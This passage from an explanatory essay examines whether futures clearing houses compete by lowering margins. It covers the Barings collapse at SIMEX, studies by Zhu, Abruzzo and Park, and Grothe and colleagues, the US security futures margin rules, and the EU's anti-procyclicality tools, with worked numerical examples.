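SIMEX didn't even have accurate figures for the positions on its own exchange. Brown and Steenbeek reproduce an example from Singapore's official inquiry, in which a client has sold 30,000 contracts and account 88888 has bought 27,000. SIMEX would charge margin on all 57,000. But if Leeson's staff recorded a fictitious sale of 26,000 contracts for the account at the end of the day, SIMEX's system would show 1,000 bought and 4,000 sold. It would then charge for 5,000, or 91% less. The staff reversed the entry the next morning. A higher margin rate would have done little to fix this, because SIMEX was applying it to the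 wrong number of contracts.

After an earthquake hit Kobe in January 1995, share prices fell and Leeson bought more. By late February he held 49% of outstanding March Nikkei contracts on SIMEX. Barings collapsed with losses of £827 million, which grew to £927 million once the exchanges closed its positions. The official British inquiry mainly blamed the bank's lack of controls.

Bongartz credits Osaka's 30% margin with comfortably covering the losses there, so the exchange didn't have to ask its members for help. That may be right, but SIMEX reported that it also had enough of Barings' money, with a much lower margin. Neither result is much evidence of whether the margins were high enough for a default of this size, because Barings' head office had kept sending cash almost until the end. If it had sent less, both exchanges would have been in trouble sooner.

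Osaka's strictness also helped push trading toward Singapore, which published less information. And information alone wasn't enough. Japan's central bank reportedly asked Osaka and Barings about the positions twice that February, but Bongartz found no evidence that Japanese regulators warned their counterparts abroad until it was too late.

SIMEX's survival was in doubt for a few days. It announced that it would double its Nikkei margins, and several American clearing members, fearing that their money would go toward Barings' losses, threatened not to pay. They paid after Singapore's monetary authority promised that the money wouldn't be used for those losses.

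Even after Barings collapsed, customers didn't obviously leave SIMEX. In the two weeks between the collapse and Barings' sale to the Dutch bank ING, SIMEX traded about 35,900 Nikkei contracts a day, slightly more than in the weeks before, while Osaka's volume fell by 18%. Traders also didn't demand a discount to hold Singapore's contract. Closing out Barings' huge position must have added to SIMEX's volume, so this doesn't prove that customers ignored the danger. But it gives little support to the idea that they would quickly punish an exchange for looking unsafe.

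Competition may have weakened a different safeguard, the limit on how large a position one trader can hold. Exchanges often relax this limit for traders who have offsetting positions elsewhere. SIMEX relaxed it for Barings without confirming that the offsetting positions existed, and Singapore's inquiry concluded that the exchange may have been too liberal. Some observers suspected that SIMEX was reluctant to upset a firm that brought it so much business while it was competing with Osaka. In the month before its collapse, Barings was the largest trader on SIMEX, with almost 9% of the exchange's volume.

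## Do clearing houses lower margins to win business?

At least some clearing houses probably do. In *Collateral competition* (2023), Grothe, Pancost and Tompaidis analyzed records of individual trades and found that clearing houses lower their collateral when their competitors hold less. Two years earlier, the same three economists had rejected the idea of a race to the bottom in a working paper.

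The Osaka case showed that customers move when margins differ. For a race to follow, clearing houses must also respond by cutting margins. This is hard to observe because margins often fall for reasons unrelated to competition, such as a calmer market or a customer adding trades that offset its existing ones. A researcher has to account for those reasons and see how much of the fall remains unexplained.

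### Competing on fees instead

A clearing house can attract customers by charging lower fees, without changing its margins. This happened in European share trading in the late 2000s, when new EU rules helped new trading platforms challenge the established exchanges. The platforms used two newer clearing houses, EMCF and EuroCCP, which competed with the incumbent, LCH.Clearnet SA. Zhu collected the three companies' price lists, rulebooks and press releases. Between 2007 and 2010, LCH.Clearnet SA's average fee for clearing a trade in Dutch shares fell from €0.65 to €0.05. EMCF cut its fee four times between March and August 2008, from €0.28 to €0.05.

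The price cut per euro traded was probably smaller, because high-speed traders were splitting their business into many small trades. If the average trade had shrunk by half, for instance, LCH.Clearnet SA's fee per euro would have fallen by 85%. Zhu didn't have the data to calculate the actual figure.

LCH.Clearnet SA's market share still fell from 22% to 16% between January 2009 and September 2010, while EMCF's rose from 19% to 29%. EMCF grew because the platforms it served were growing and because it started clearing for Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges. At the time, a clearing house could hardly get any trades from a platform that used a different one, so neither could have won many of the other's trades, even by halving its margins. Around the time Zhu finished her study, four clearing houses, including EMCF and EuroCCP, set up links with each other on two of the new platforms, so her evidence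 ends just as it was becoming easier to compete on margin.

Clearing houses can also change what collateral costs their members without changing how much they collect. In February 2008 EMCF raised the interest it paid on euro cash by a quarter of a percentage point. In January 2010 LCH.Clearnet SA increased the interest it kept from 0.13 to 0.25 percentage points. On €1 billion of cash, that would raise its income from €1.3 million to €2.5 million a year. A clearing house that makes money this way has some reason to collect more margin, which works against the pressure to compete by lowering it.

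### EMCF's shorter liquidation period

Zhu found "no solid evidence" that competition had weakened risk management, but one change she recorded looks a lot like a margin cut. In 2009 EMCF reduced the time it assumed it would need to sell a defaulter's shares from five days to three. If margin grows with the square root of that time, the change cut margin by 23%. Of the other two clearing houses, one also shortened its period and the other lengthened it, leaving all three at three days. Zhu saw this mostly as harmonization that competition had sped up.

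She also argued that other contributions from members made up for the shorter period. In 2010, the year after the cut, EMCF raised members' default fund contributions from 2% of their average margin to 7.5%, and added a charge for positions that were large compared with the market. The table shows the combined effect that the shorter period and the bigger default fund would have on ten members that each posted €100 million of margin before the cut. It leaves out the charge for large positions, which would raise the total somewhat.

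| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Margin from each member | €100 million | €77 million |
| Default fund contribution from each member | €2 million | €6 million |
| All collateral held | €1,020 million | €833 million |
| Available if one member defaults | €120 million | €136 million |
| Part of this that belongs to other members | €18 million | €52 million |
| Available if two members default together | €220 million | €213 million |

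In this example, EMCF holds 18% less collateral in total but has more to draw on if a single member fails, so Zhu's claim that the usable resources hadn't shrunk is defensible. But nearly three times as much of the money now comes from members who had nothing to do with the failed trades. The cut makes trading cheaper for each member but leaves the other members with more of the risk if one fails.

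EMCF itself had little to lose. It had only €18 million of its own capital, and under its rules that capital would cover losses only after two rounds of contributions from the surviving members.

Despite competition, LCH.Clearnet SA kept its margin standard above the regulatory minimum. Its margins were meant to cover 99.7% of price moves, while EMCF's and EuroCCP's covered the required 99%. If price moves are normally distributed, the higher standard requires 18% more collateral. None of the three clearing houses relaxed its entry requirements, perhaps because existing members would have objected to sharing losses with weaker firms.

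Zhu acknowledged that she had no complete record of the clearing houses' changes and that she worked from their published rules, not the margins they actually collected. EMCF's model also wasn't fully public, so she might not have known if EMCF had adjusted a setting less visible than the number of days.

### CME's response to ICE's margins

Futures exchanges in the United States announce their margins in dollars per contract, which makes changes easier to follow. In *An Empirical Analysis of Futures Margin Changes*, Abruzzo and Park (2014) studied a range of contracts at CME Group, a Chicago exchange company that competes with Intercontinental Exchange (ICE). They found some evidence that the gap between the two companies' margins was an important driver of CME's margin changes, even after controlling for volatility and other influences.

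Suppose CME requires $5,000 in margin on a contract and ICE requires $4,000 on a similar one. If CME then lowers its margin with no change in volatility to explain the cut, the $1,000 gap is a plausible reason.

CME might sensibly move its margin toward ICE's even if it didn't fear losing customers. ICE's margin is also an estimate of risk, made by people who study the same market, and they may have noticed something that CME's formula missed. The gap can also lead CME to raise its margin when ICE's is higher. Abruzzo and Park's result is good evidence that CME paid attention to its rival, but it doesn't establish that either company's margins ended up too low.

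The other main finding is evidence against an aggressive race to lower margins. CME raised margins quickly when volatility jumped but didn't lower them right away when it subsided. A company desperate to undercut ICE would have cut margins whenever markets were calm.

Hedegaard's *Causes and Consequences of Margin Levels in Futures Markets* (2014) used margins for 16 commodity futures between 2000 and 2011, obtained through a freedom of information request. He concluded that CME set them systematically according to volatility. He also found that higher margins drove away both speculators and hedgers (traders who use futures to reduce a risk they already have). These findings are compatible with Abruzzo and Park's if volatility explains most of the margin and competition some of the rest. They also suggest that CME had a commercial reason to care about the gap.

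### A positive link with two explanations

*Empirical analysis of collateral at central counterparties*, a working paper by Grothe, Pancost and Tompaidis (2021), used data that EU law requires clearing houses to report. Each record covered one member's portfolio at one clearing house on one day in 2019 or 2020. Many of the 3.6 million records were incomplete, often because they didn't identify the member, and 1.1 million remained after cleaning.

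The economists concluded that clearing houses were not in a race to the bottom. They reasoned that a clearing house in such a race would offer lower margins to members with a lot of business elsewhere, since those are the customers it could poach. A member's margin there should then fall as its margin at other clearing houses rose. Instead, when a member's margin elsewhere doubled, the margin on its portfolio at the clearing house rose by about 11%, after the economists allowed for the portfolio's size and riskiness and for market conditions.

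But this test could detect a race only if clearing houses competed by giving discounts to particular members. If a clearing house cut margins for everybody, that would look like evidence against a race in this test, as the last row of this table shows. The figures are invented, apart from the 11%.

| What happens | Member's margin elsewhere | Member's margin here | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clearing house gives a discount to a member whose business elsewhere has grown | 100 to 200 | 100 to 90 | Negative |
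| The clearing house charges that member more, because its total position is now harder to sell | 100 to 200 | 100 to 111 | Positive |
| Markets calm down and every clearing house needs less | 100 to 80 | 100 to 80 | Positive |
| Rivals cut their margins and the clearing house matches them | 100 to 80 | 100 to 80 | Positive |

The second row shows the cautious behavior that Glasserman and colleagues recommended for dealers who split their positions, and the fourth shows a race to the bottom. A positive link is equally consistent with both.

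The 2023 version again found that collateral at one clearing house rises and falls with collateral at its competitors, but this time Grothe and colleagues interpreted the link as competition. The link was stronger when positions at the different clearing houses were more correlated, which makes sense if clearing houses compete hardest over business that members could easily move. But correlated positions also tend to become riskier or safer together, which would produce a similar pattern if the statistical controls missed part of the change in risk. They could have missed a lot, since the controls in the 2021 paper explained only about a quarter of the variation in margins.

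The later interpretation is still more convincing, partly because the case against a race was weaker than it sounded. Grothe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the effect of margin held elsewhere was "never negative" at any of the five clearing houses they examined separately. Two of the five estimates were negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. At one of these two clearing houses, the data were consistent with anything from a 16% cut to an 8% increase in a member's margin there when its margin elsewhere doubled. The test also relied on about 100 members, because most of the 800 or so in the data used only one clearing house.

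Margin breaches offered a second test. If clearing houses were giving discounts to members with business elsewhere, those members should have had more breaches, and they didn't. Again, this test compares members with each other, so it can't detect a margin cut that they all received.

Overall, losses exceeded the required margin on 0.59% of portfolio-days, or about one in 170. A breach rate below 1% isn't very reassuring on its own, because the study compared margin with a single day's loss, and clearing houses usually plan for a sale that takes longer than a day. If losses followed a normal curve, a margin that covers 99% of two-day losses should fall short of a one-day loss no more than about once in a thousand days. The higher actual rate doesn't prove that margins were thin, because real markets have more extreme days than the normal curve allows for, and this period included the start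 of the pandemic.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In the model in Grothe and colleagues' 2023 paper, a monopolistic clearing house requires more collateral than competing ones do. *Competition among Exchanges* (Santos and Scheinkman, 2001) finds instead that when financial intermediaries can see how creditworthy their customers are, a monopolist asks for too little collateral and competing intermediaries ask for the right amount.

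### Lower margins that are just as safe

A customer can post much less margin at one clearing house than at two for the same coverage. Suppose a fund has bought $10 million of futures on one stock index and sold $10 million on a similar one, and both indexes have a daily volatility of 2%. If the fund holds the positions at different clearing houses, each clearing house needs about $465,000 to cover 99% of one-day losses, or $930,000 in total.

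If one clearing house holds both, a gain on one position will usually cancel most of the loss on the other. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two indexes, the volatility of the combined position is:

√(2 × (1 − 0.9)) × $200,000 ≈ $89,000

The fund posts 78% less margin, and the remaining $208,000 still covers its losses on 99% of days.

The correlation might weaken in a crisis. If it drops to 0.5, the $208,000 covers only 85% of days, and breaches become about fifteen times as frequent. LCH.Clearnet warned in a white paper that such offsets reduce risk only if the margin model captures how reliable the correlations are under stress, and that this matters most for the strong correlations that hedging relies on. Nasdaq's 50% discount for Einar Aas was an offset of this kind, and it failed when German and Nordic power prices moved apart.

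A clearing house that advertises generous offsets could be recognising a real reduction in risk or providing less protection, and the customer posts less margin either way. How often losses breach the margin is a better guide than the amount of margin. In the data that Grothe and colleagues used in 2021, a portfolio that doubled in size needed only about a third more margin. (The paper gives 44%, but its coefficient of 0.416 implies 33%.) They suggested that larger portfolios may contain more trades that cancel out. The probability of a breach also fell by about a quarter when a portfolio doubled, so the lower margin per euro doesn't seem to have reduced protection.

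Splitting business between clearing houses loses these savings, and clients pay for it. Benos, Huang and colleagues (2019) found that the same dollar interest rate swaps had different prices depending on whether traders cleared them at CME or at LCH in London. They argued that dealers can't offset a swap at one against a swap at the other, so they post margin on both and pass on the cost.

### Do customers want low margins or safe clearing houses?

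Some of the biggest customers seem to care about safety. *On the Choice of Central Counterparties in the EU* (Demange and Piquard, 2022), a Banque de France working paper, studied 12 large dealers in credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. The swaps covered three indexes of borrowers, and the dealers could clear them at either of the clearing houses LCH SA and ICE Clear Europe. Eleven of the dealers belonged to banks that regulators consider important to the whole financial system.

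If these dealers had wanted to save on collateral, they would have sent each new trade to the clearing house where it offset an old one. A dealer that had bought protection at LCH SA and sold it at ICE, for example, would take a new purchase to ICE. The dealers didn't do this systematically. About 35% of the pairs that traded with each other always used the same clearing house. For the largest index, using two clearing houses instead of one left the dealers with up to €35 billion of extra positions.

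They did prefer the clearing house with the larger default fund relative to the biggest losses in its stress tests. Demange and Piquard concluded that clearing houses have no incentive to enter a race to the bottom for customers like these.

Demange and Piquard couldn't see how much margin each dealer paid, so they used the dealers' positions as a stand-in. This can show whether dealers took advantage of offsets, but not what they would do if ICE cut all its margins by 20%. Dealers were also less likely to choose a clearing house when it held more margin and default fund money for each euro of positions. Demange and Piquard took this as a sign that dealers saw the extra money as a response to riskier members or products, but dealers who simply disliked posting collateral would have made the same choice.

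Even so, large dealers have good reason to be different. In an earlier version of their paper, *On the market structure of central counterparties in the EU* (2021), Demange and Piquard pointed out that collecting less collateral makes clearing cheaper but also worse as insurance. A dealer that is a clearing member notices both effects, because it shares in other members' losses. A hedge fund or small trader that clears through a bank posts margin but doesn't pay into the default fund, so it has less reason to worry about how well others are covered.

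This may account for much of the disagreement between the studies. Margin was mainly a cost for the traders who moved from Osaka to Singapore and for the hedgers and speculators in Hedegaard's data. The 12 dealers were also insuring each other against default. In the market Zhu studied, the trading platform largely determined which clearing house traders used, so a lower margin couldn't win much business. A clearing house has most to gain from cutting margins when its customers can switch easily and won't have to pay for each other's defaults.

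Energy Risk's *EEX futures contract triggers margining spat* reports that rival clearing houses criticized the European Energy Exchange (EEX) for advertising margins below those of three competitors. A senior source at one exchange said that "margins should not be used as a marketing tool" and called the practice very unusual. The critics had business to lose, and their complaint isn't evidence that EEX's margins were unsafe. But if the industry disapproves of open competition over margin, clearing houses that want to compete have a reason to do it through technical settings that few customers or journalists would notice, such as EMCF's liquidation period.

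The competition to clear US government bonds, which began in earnest in 2025 and 2026, gives clearing houses several such settings to choose from. Li, in *CCP Competition, Margins, and Crowding in US Treasury Market*, models clearing houses that compete on four things:

- **Fees.** A cut costs the clearing house revenue but leaves the margin intact.
- **A multiplier on all margins.** Reducing it from 1 to 0.8 lowers cover from 99% of days to about 97% on a normal curve, which triples the number of breaches.
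- **Discounts for offsetting positions.** These are safe for as long as the correlations hold.
- **The speed at which the model forgets old price moves.** If each day's weight in the volatility estimate is 99% of the next day's, a shock loses half its influence after 69 trading days. At 97%, it takes 23 days, so margins come down much sooner after a crisis.

Any of these can make one clearing house cheaper than another. A bond trader comparing total costs would have trouble telling whether a lower cost came from a genuine saving or from a margin model whose data no longer included the last crisis.

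## Do legal minimum margins stop exchanges from undercutting each other?

Legal minimum margins stop the deepest cuts, but exchanges can still compete on margin above the minimum. Some kinds of minimum also still allow a clearing house to cut its margins substantially.

The simplest legal minimum is a fixed percentage, such as 15% of a position's value. Anyone can check it, but it treats stable and volatile shares alike. A statistical standard requires margin to cover a given proportion of likely losses, such as 99%. This adjusts to risk, but the clearing house estimates those losses itself. A comparability rule requires margin on one product to be at least as high as margin on a similar one. This keeps one market from undercutting another, but if the similar product's margin falls, the minimum can fall with it.

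American futures on single stocks have been subject to a fixed percentage and a comparability rule at the same time.

### Why Congress tied futures to options

The United States banned futures on single stocks until 2000. Congress then allowed them under the joint supervision of the SEC, which regulates securities, and the CFTC, which regulates futures. The law calls these contracts and futures on narrow stock indexes "security futures."

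Options exchanges already offered something very similar to a future on a share. A trader who expects a share to rise can buy a future on it, or can buy a call option and sell a put option with the same exercise price and expiry date. The trader gains on the call if the share rises and loses on the put if it falls, so the pair behaves much like the future. If the future required less margin, traders might leave the options exchanges for that reason alone.

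Congress wanted to stop exchanges from undercutting each other on margin. The CFTC and SEC's *Customer Margin Rules Relating to Security Futures* (2020) quotes Representative Dingell, who said that consistent margins would keep stock futures from having "an unfair competitive advantage" over stock options and keep margins from being "set dangerously low". The law requires margin on security futures to be consistent with margin on comparable options traded on American exchanges, and no lower than the lowest margin on any of those options.

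In 2002 the two regulators required brokers to collect a margin of at least 20% of a contract's current value from their customers, because every American options exchange required 20% from customers who sold comparable stock options. A customer with $10 million of security futures therefore had to post at least $2 million. The clearing house used a risk model to set its own margins for the brokers.

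The regulators also published a table of lower minimums for offsetting positions. For example, a customer who had bought one future and sold another on the same stock needed only 5% margin. The table left exchanges less room to compete by offering larger discounts for offsets.

### From 20% to 15%

Then margins on options fell. From the mid-2000s, options exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body tried out a system called portfolio margin, which became permanent in 2008. The broker calculates the most a customer's positions in one stock would lose if the stock's price moved by up to 15% in either direction, and collects that amount as margin. A customer with a single unhedged position posts about 15%.

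In August 2008 OneChicago, an exchange for security futures, asked the regulators to lower its minimum margin to 15% as well. The regulators formally proposed this 11 years later. The SEC's commissioners backed the proposal by four votes to one (Rosen, 2019, *SEC approves proposed amendments to lower margins for security futures*), and both regulators adopted it in 2020.

Two companies that run options exchanges, Cboe and MIAX, objected that the cut would give futures the advantage Congress had tried to prevent. Options customers still had to post 20% unless they had a portfolio margin account, which generally required $100,000 to $500,000 to open. A small customer would therefore post less for a future than for the options that could replace it. Cboe and MIAX said that customers had traded more than 700,000 option contracts in June 2019 to imitate security futures.

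The regulators answered that the law compares margins on security futures with the lowest margin on any comparable option, regardless of account type. One of the law's supporters in Congress had explained in 2000 that if options exchanges charged different margins, security futures could match the lowest. So under the comparability rule, a margin cut in one market can become a reason for a cut in the other. The main protection is that options exchanges generally need the SEC's approval to change their margin rules.

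OneChicago complained that 15% was still too high. It wanted brokers to use risk models, as clearing houses do, and estimated what each approach would have meant for its customers in the year to August 2019:

| Rule | Margin collected |
|---|---|
| 20% minimum | $540 million |
| 15% minimum | $410 million |
| Risk model | $210 million |

The regulators refused to use models to set margins on security futures because the margins could then be lower than those on options. They accepted that models might produce more efficient margins, but the law didn't let them choose models for security futures while margins on options were fixed percentages.

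### Was 15% enough?

CFTC staff checked daily price moves for 74 of the most actively traded security futures between November 2002 and June 2010. A 20% margin was too small 99 times, and a 15% margin 195 times. Cutting the margin from 20% to 15% would therefore have roughly doubled the number of breaches, but 15% still covered 99.81% of daily moves, compared with 99.91% for 20%. The data included the 2008 crisis but not the market turmoil of March 2020. CFTC commissioner Dan Berkovitz, explaining his vote in *Supporting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Margin Requirements* (2020), said the rule created "no new risks to the financial system".

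Individual stocks varied widely around those averages. In a sample of 20 security futures that OneChicago submitted, the clearing house's model required less than 15% for 17 of them and 17.7%, 20% and 23% for the other three. The minimum therefore forced customers to post extra margin on the safer contracts but was too low for the riskiest ones. A broker could charge a customer 15% on the contract that needed 23% and still comply with the minimum. The clearing house would demand the full 23% from the broker, which would have to supply the difference itself and would lose money if the customer defaulted.

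*Customer Margin Rules Relating to Security Futures* (2019), the CFTC and SEC's original proposal, acknowledged that brokers might lower margins to win customers and end up collecting only the minimum, whatever the market conditions. It also mentioned a possible race to the bottom among brokers that can't tell which customers are reliable. The SEC considered that less relevant here than the problem that brokers weigh their own losses when they set margins but ignore the harm that heavy borrowing can do to the financial system.

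The lower minimum was never tested, because OneChicago, the only American exchange listing security futures at the time, stopped trading in September 2020, three months before the rule took effect. Its volume had halved from about 15 million contracts in 2017 to 7.4 million in 2019, which it blamed at least partly on its margins.

The CFTC doubted that margin was the main cause, because most of OneChicago's customers could have qualified for the 15% rate by moving to portfolio margin accounts but hadn't. However, the SEC didn't know of any broker that offered such accounts for security futures, and OneChicago said that operational problems at securities firms kept almost all positions in ordinary futures accounts. If customers couldn't get the lower margin, their failure to move is weak evidence that they didn't want it. But taxes and competing products may also have hurt OneChicago, so its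 closure doesn't prove that the 20% minimum was to blame.

### Two clearing houses that both meet a 99% standard

Statistical standards avoid the problem of charging the same percentage for every stock. In the United States, CFTC Rule 39.13 requires clearing houses to use a confidence level of at least 99% and to assume that closing out a defaulter's positions takes a set length of time. This stops a clearing house from cutting margins just by assuming a faster sale. The EU's minimum confidence level is 99% or 99.5%, depending on the product.

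These rules still leave important choices to the clearing house. Suppose an index's daily volatility was 1% in nine calm years and 3% in one crisis year some time ago. Within each year, its daily returns are normally distributed. Three clearing houses set margin on a $10 million position to cover 99% of one-day losses, but they use the data differently.

| Clearing house | How it estimates losses | Margin | Expected breaches in a calm year | Expected breaches in a crisis year, if margin doesn't change |
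|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Price moves from the past year, which was calm | $233,000 | 2.5 | 55 |
| B | Price moves from all ten years | $385,000 | Almost none | 25 |
| C | All ten years, with each price move rescaled to today's volatility | $233,000 | 2.5 | 55 |

Exchange A's margin is about 40% lower than Exchange B's, and both can truthfully say they cover 99% of the losses in their data. Exchange C uses the same ten years of data as B, but its model shrinks the price moves from the crisis to a third of their original size because the market is now calm, so its margin is the same as A's.

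In a crisis, A and C would raise their margins as the new price moves entered their calculations, C faster than A. Until then, they would have much less protection than B. None of the three methods is obviously dishonest. When Nasdaq set its margin for the power trader Einar Aas, its formula also started from a single year of price moves.

The choice of data can matter more than the percentage in the rule. Raising A's standard from 99% to 99.5% would increase its margin by 11%, while switching to B's method would increase it by 65%.

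### The case against high minimums

After share prices crashed in October 1987, the Brady Commission and Nicholas Katzenbach, in a report for the New York Stock Exchange, called for higher, federally regulated margins on stock index futures. They argued that index futures and shares were so alike that their margins should match, an early version of the comparability rule. They also argued that low futures margins encouraged speculation that made share prices more volatile.

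The stock exchange had a commercial interest in this. By 1984, the daily value of index futures traded at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had overtaken that of shares traded in New York.

The Chicago Fed replied that the two kinds of margin served different purposes and that futures needed less margin. An index is less risky than a single company's shares, because one company's bad news affects it only slightly. Futures traders also had to meet margin calls before the next day's trading, while stock investors had seven business days, during which prices could keep falling. The futures exchanges had raised margins when volatility rose, and no CME clearing member had defaulted.

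The absence of defaults is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that margins were high enough, because no crash tested them by bankrupting a large member.

The Chicago Fed also thought higher margins might have made the crash worse. Many large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures as share prices fell. According to the CME's data, speculators bought more index futures than they sold on October 19, the day of the crash. If high margins had driven those speculators away, the large investors would have had to sell shares instead, which would have pushed prices down further.

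Later evidence supports part of this argument. Higher margins drove away hedgers as well as speculators in Hedegaard's commodity data. A farmer or airline that gives up a hedge because the margin is too expensive remains exposed to the risk it wanted to avoid. Hedegaard also found that volatility was about 50% higher on the day of a margin increase, but it's hard to know how much of that the margin change caused, since exchanges raise margins when they expect trouble.

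Moser's *Determining margin for futures contracts* (1992), a Chicago Fed article, reviewed the theory and existing evidence, ran new tests, and found no support for the claim that higher margins reduce volatility. Ito and Lin reached a similar result for Osaka and Singapore. The evidence for using minimum margins to calm the market is therefore poor.

A minimum margin can protect against default even if it doesn't calm the market. Suppose a customer holds $10 million of futures and goes bankrupt as the price falls by 12%, and the fall would be the same size whatever the margin. A 15% margin covers the $1.2 million loss, but a 10% margin leaves $200,000 for somebody else to pay.

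The evidence about hedgers is a better argument against setting the minimum very high than against having one. In the CFTC's data on security futures, raising margin from 15% to 20% would have covered about one more daily price move in every thousand, but customers would have had to post a third more collateral every day.

Hedegaard's data are mostly reassuring about whether exchanges would set adequate margins without a legal minimum. From 2000 to 2011, the CME's margins averaged 2.5 times a contract's daily volatility, enough to cover 99.4% of one-day losses if price changes follow a normal curve, and the CFTC didn't adopt Rule 39.13 until 2011. However, some contracts could have had much thinner margins than the average, and extreme price changes are more common than they would be under a normal curve. Moser found only mixed evidence that exchanges set margins prudently. His tests didn't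 confirm that they adjusted margins in response to earlier volatility, although Hedegaard later found that the CME did.

### How trade and margin cuts escape the rule

A minimum applies only to the products and venues the law covers. Under American law, regulators compare security futures with options on American exchanges, so they had no direct way to take account of margins on other substitutes. OneChicago said its customers could get the same exposure through privately negotiated equity swaps or stock loans, sometimes at a much lower cost. Even a well-chosen minimum can send business to a market where regulators see less of it.

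Foreign exchanges can also require lower margins. Eurex, a German exchange, set margins with a risk model, and on one day in July 2019 it required margins of 6.64% to 14.71% on futures on the American stocks in the Dow Jones index. OneChicago's minimum for futures on the same stocks was 20%.

The CFTC and SEC noted that Eurex nevertheless had much less trade in futures on American stocks than OneChicago did, and the CFTC took this as a sign that margin wasn't the main influence on demand. But only certain qualified American traders could use single-stock futures at foreign exchanges like Eurex, and only for shares in foreign companies. They couldn't take their trade in American stocks to Germany the way Osaka's customers had moved their business to Singapore. A country can make its minimum harder to escape by restricting access to foreign markets, but its traders then lose the choice of a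 venue that may be cheaper and just as safe.

A clearing house can also cut margins without any trades moving to another clearing house. A 99% standard alone doesn't keep margins from shrinking in calm markets, though some regulators also review margin models and have rules to prevent this. If clearing house B adopted A's method, it could cut its margins by 40% and still meet the standard. A supervisor who only counted breaches during a calm year would see two or three in 250 trading days, which the standard allows.

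## How do regulators keep margins from shrinking in calm markets, and notice when they do?

The European Union makes clearing houses charge more in calm markets than their models alone would require, so that margins have less far to rise in a crisis. To notice cuts, its regulators require clearing houses to compare margins with losses every day, get approval for big changes to their models, and show members how those models work. These checks are fairly good at catching a clearing house that falls below the legal standard, but much weaker at catching one that cuts margin it held above that standard.

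### How calm markets and competition lower margins together

Most margin models estimate risk from recent price moves, so the estimate drops after a quiet year and jumps when prices become volatile again. This tendency is called procyclicality. *A comparative analysis of tools to limit the procyclicality of initial margin*, a Bank of England paper, calculated the margin on an unchanged portfolio over four years, always using the latest 500 days of prices. The highest margin was about 2.3 times the lowest.

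A jump like that can make a crisis worse, because traders all need cash at the same time. Suppose the fund with $10 million of index futures has posted 4%, or $400,000. The index falls 5%, and the clearing house raises margin to 10%. The fund owes $500,000 for its loss, plus $550,000 to bring its margin up to 10% of a position now worth $9.5 million. If it and other funds sell shares to raise the money, prices fall further and margins may rise again.

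A cautious clearing house could keep its margin at 6% when its model's figure falls to 4%. But if a rival follows its own model down to 4%, the cautious clearing house's customers have to post 50% more margin for the same position. The rival's margin fell automatically, not through an aggressive decision, but the cautious clearing house still has to choose between losing business and giving up its cushion, perhaps years before a crisis would show whether the cushion was worth having. Exchanges don't always give in to this pressure. Abruzzo and Park found that CME was slow to lower margins after volatility subsided.

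### The jump in Nikkei margins in March 2020

When share prices crashed at the start of the pandemic, the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation, which clears Osaka's trades, more than doubled margins on Nikkei 225 futures within days. *Asia CCPs forced to hike margins rapidly during equities rout*, a Risk.net article, reports that clearing members had to meet large margin calls during the trading day. Dealers said this confirmed their long-held concern that exchanges compete on margin to attract trading in benchmark contracts.

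They may have been right, but the jump alone is weak evidence. Dealers had to find the cash, so they had reason to complain. Modelled margins can also more than double without any competition, as they did in the Bank of England's example, though over a period of up to four years. Better evidence would be that the clearing house had chosen a less cautious model, or set margins below its model's figure, because a rival was cheaper.

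Grothe and colleagues found that margins at EU clearing houses also rose significantly in 2020, even after accounting for market volatility and the riskiness of each portfolio. The frequency of margin breaches did not change significantly. The clearing houses seem to have kept pace with the growing risk, but they did it by asking traders for much more money during a crisis.

### The EU's three tools

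Since March 2013, Article 28 of an EU regulation on clearing houses has required them to use at least one of three anti-procyclicality tools. Better Regulation's *Article 28 Procyclicality* (2013), a consolidated copy of the law, lists them:

- **A buffer.** The clearing house adds at least 25% to the margin it has calculated, and may temporarily use up this extra amount when margins are rising significantly.
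- **A stress weight.** It gives at least 25% of the weight in its calculation to data from stressed markets.
- **A floor.** It never charges less than it would if it estimated volatility from ten years of data.

Suppose the model's margin is 4% in a calm market and 10% in a stressed one, and a margin based on ten years of data would be 6%. The table shows how each tool affects a $10 million position, assuming the position's value doesn't change and the clearing house releases the whole buffer in the crisis.

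| Tool | Calm-market margin | Extra cash needed when margin reaches 10% | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4%, or $400,000 | $600,000 | 2.5 times |
| Buffer | 4% × 1.25 = 5%, or $500,000 | $500,000 | 2 times |
| Stress weight | 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 10% = 5.5%, or $550,000 | $450,000 | 1.8 times |
| Floor | 6%, or $600,000 | $400,000 | 1.7 times |

The buffer helps only if the clearing house releases it in time. If it keeps adding 25% throughout the crisis, margin rises to 12.5% and the fund needs an extra $750,000, which is more than it would have needed without the buffer. ESMA's *Review of the RTS with respect to the procyclicality of CCP margin* (2023) found no rule for when to release the buffer that worked best for every product and crisis. It proposed that clearing houses set thresholds in advance but remain free to depart from them.

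With the stress weight, no one has to make such a decision. As the model's margin approaches 10%, the gap between the calm and stressed figures closes and the extra charge shrinks to zero. But the charge can shrink too slowly. If the model's margin rises from 4% to 7% in two days, the fund's margin rises from 5.5% to 7.75%. Removing the rest of the charge at once would hold it to 7%, making the increase a third smaller.

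The floor has the most effect in very calm markets and no effect once the model's margin is above 6%. A fund whose margin starts at 7% faces the same jump to 10% as it would without the floor.

If a long calm lowers the model's margin to 2% and the other figures stay the same, the buffer produces a margin of 2.5%, the stress weight 4% and the floor 6%. The buffer protects least against a slow decline because it shrinks along with the margin. ESMA recognized this in 2023 and proposed that clearing houses using the buffer should at least consider adding a floor.

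### How much choice clearing houses have

A clearing house can pick whichever tool its customers find cheapest. In the example, a clearing house with the buffer charges 5% and one with the floor charges 6%. Both comply with the law, but customers of the one with the buffer post a sixth less margin. ESMA proposed that clearing houses justify their choice, taking into account their products, members and risk management. It thought making them test all three tools against each other would be an unnecessary burden.

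Clearing houses also have discretion in how they apply each tool. The regulation doesn't define a stressed market or set how far back they must look for one. If a clearing house chose a milder episode, with a margin of 6% instead of 10%, its calm-market margin under the stress weight would be only 4.5%.

At first, ESMA wanted to require clearing houses to use the worst historical episodes from their stress tests, which go back as far as 30 years. Most clearing houses thought this too restrictive. Some argued that traders' own margin would then have to cover extreme losses meant for the default fund. ESMA then gave them more freedom to choose episodes, as long as these came from highly volatile periods.

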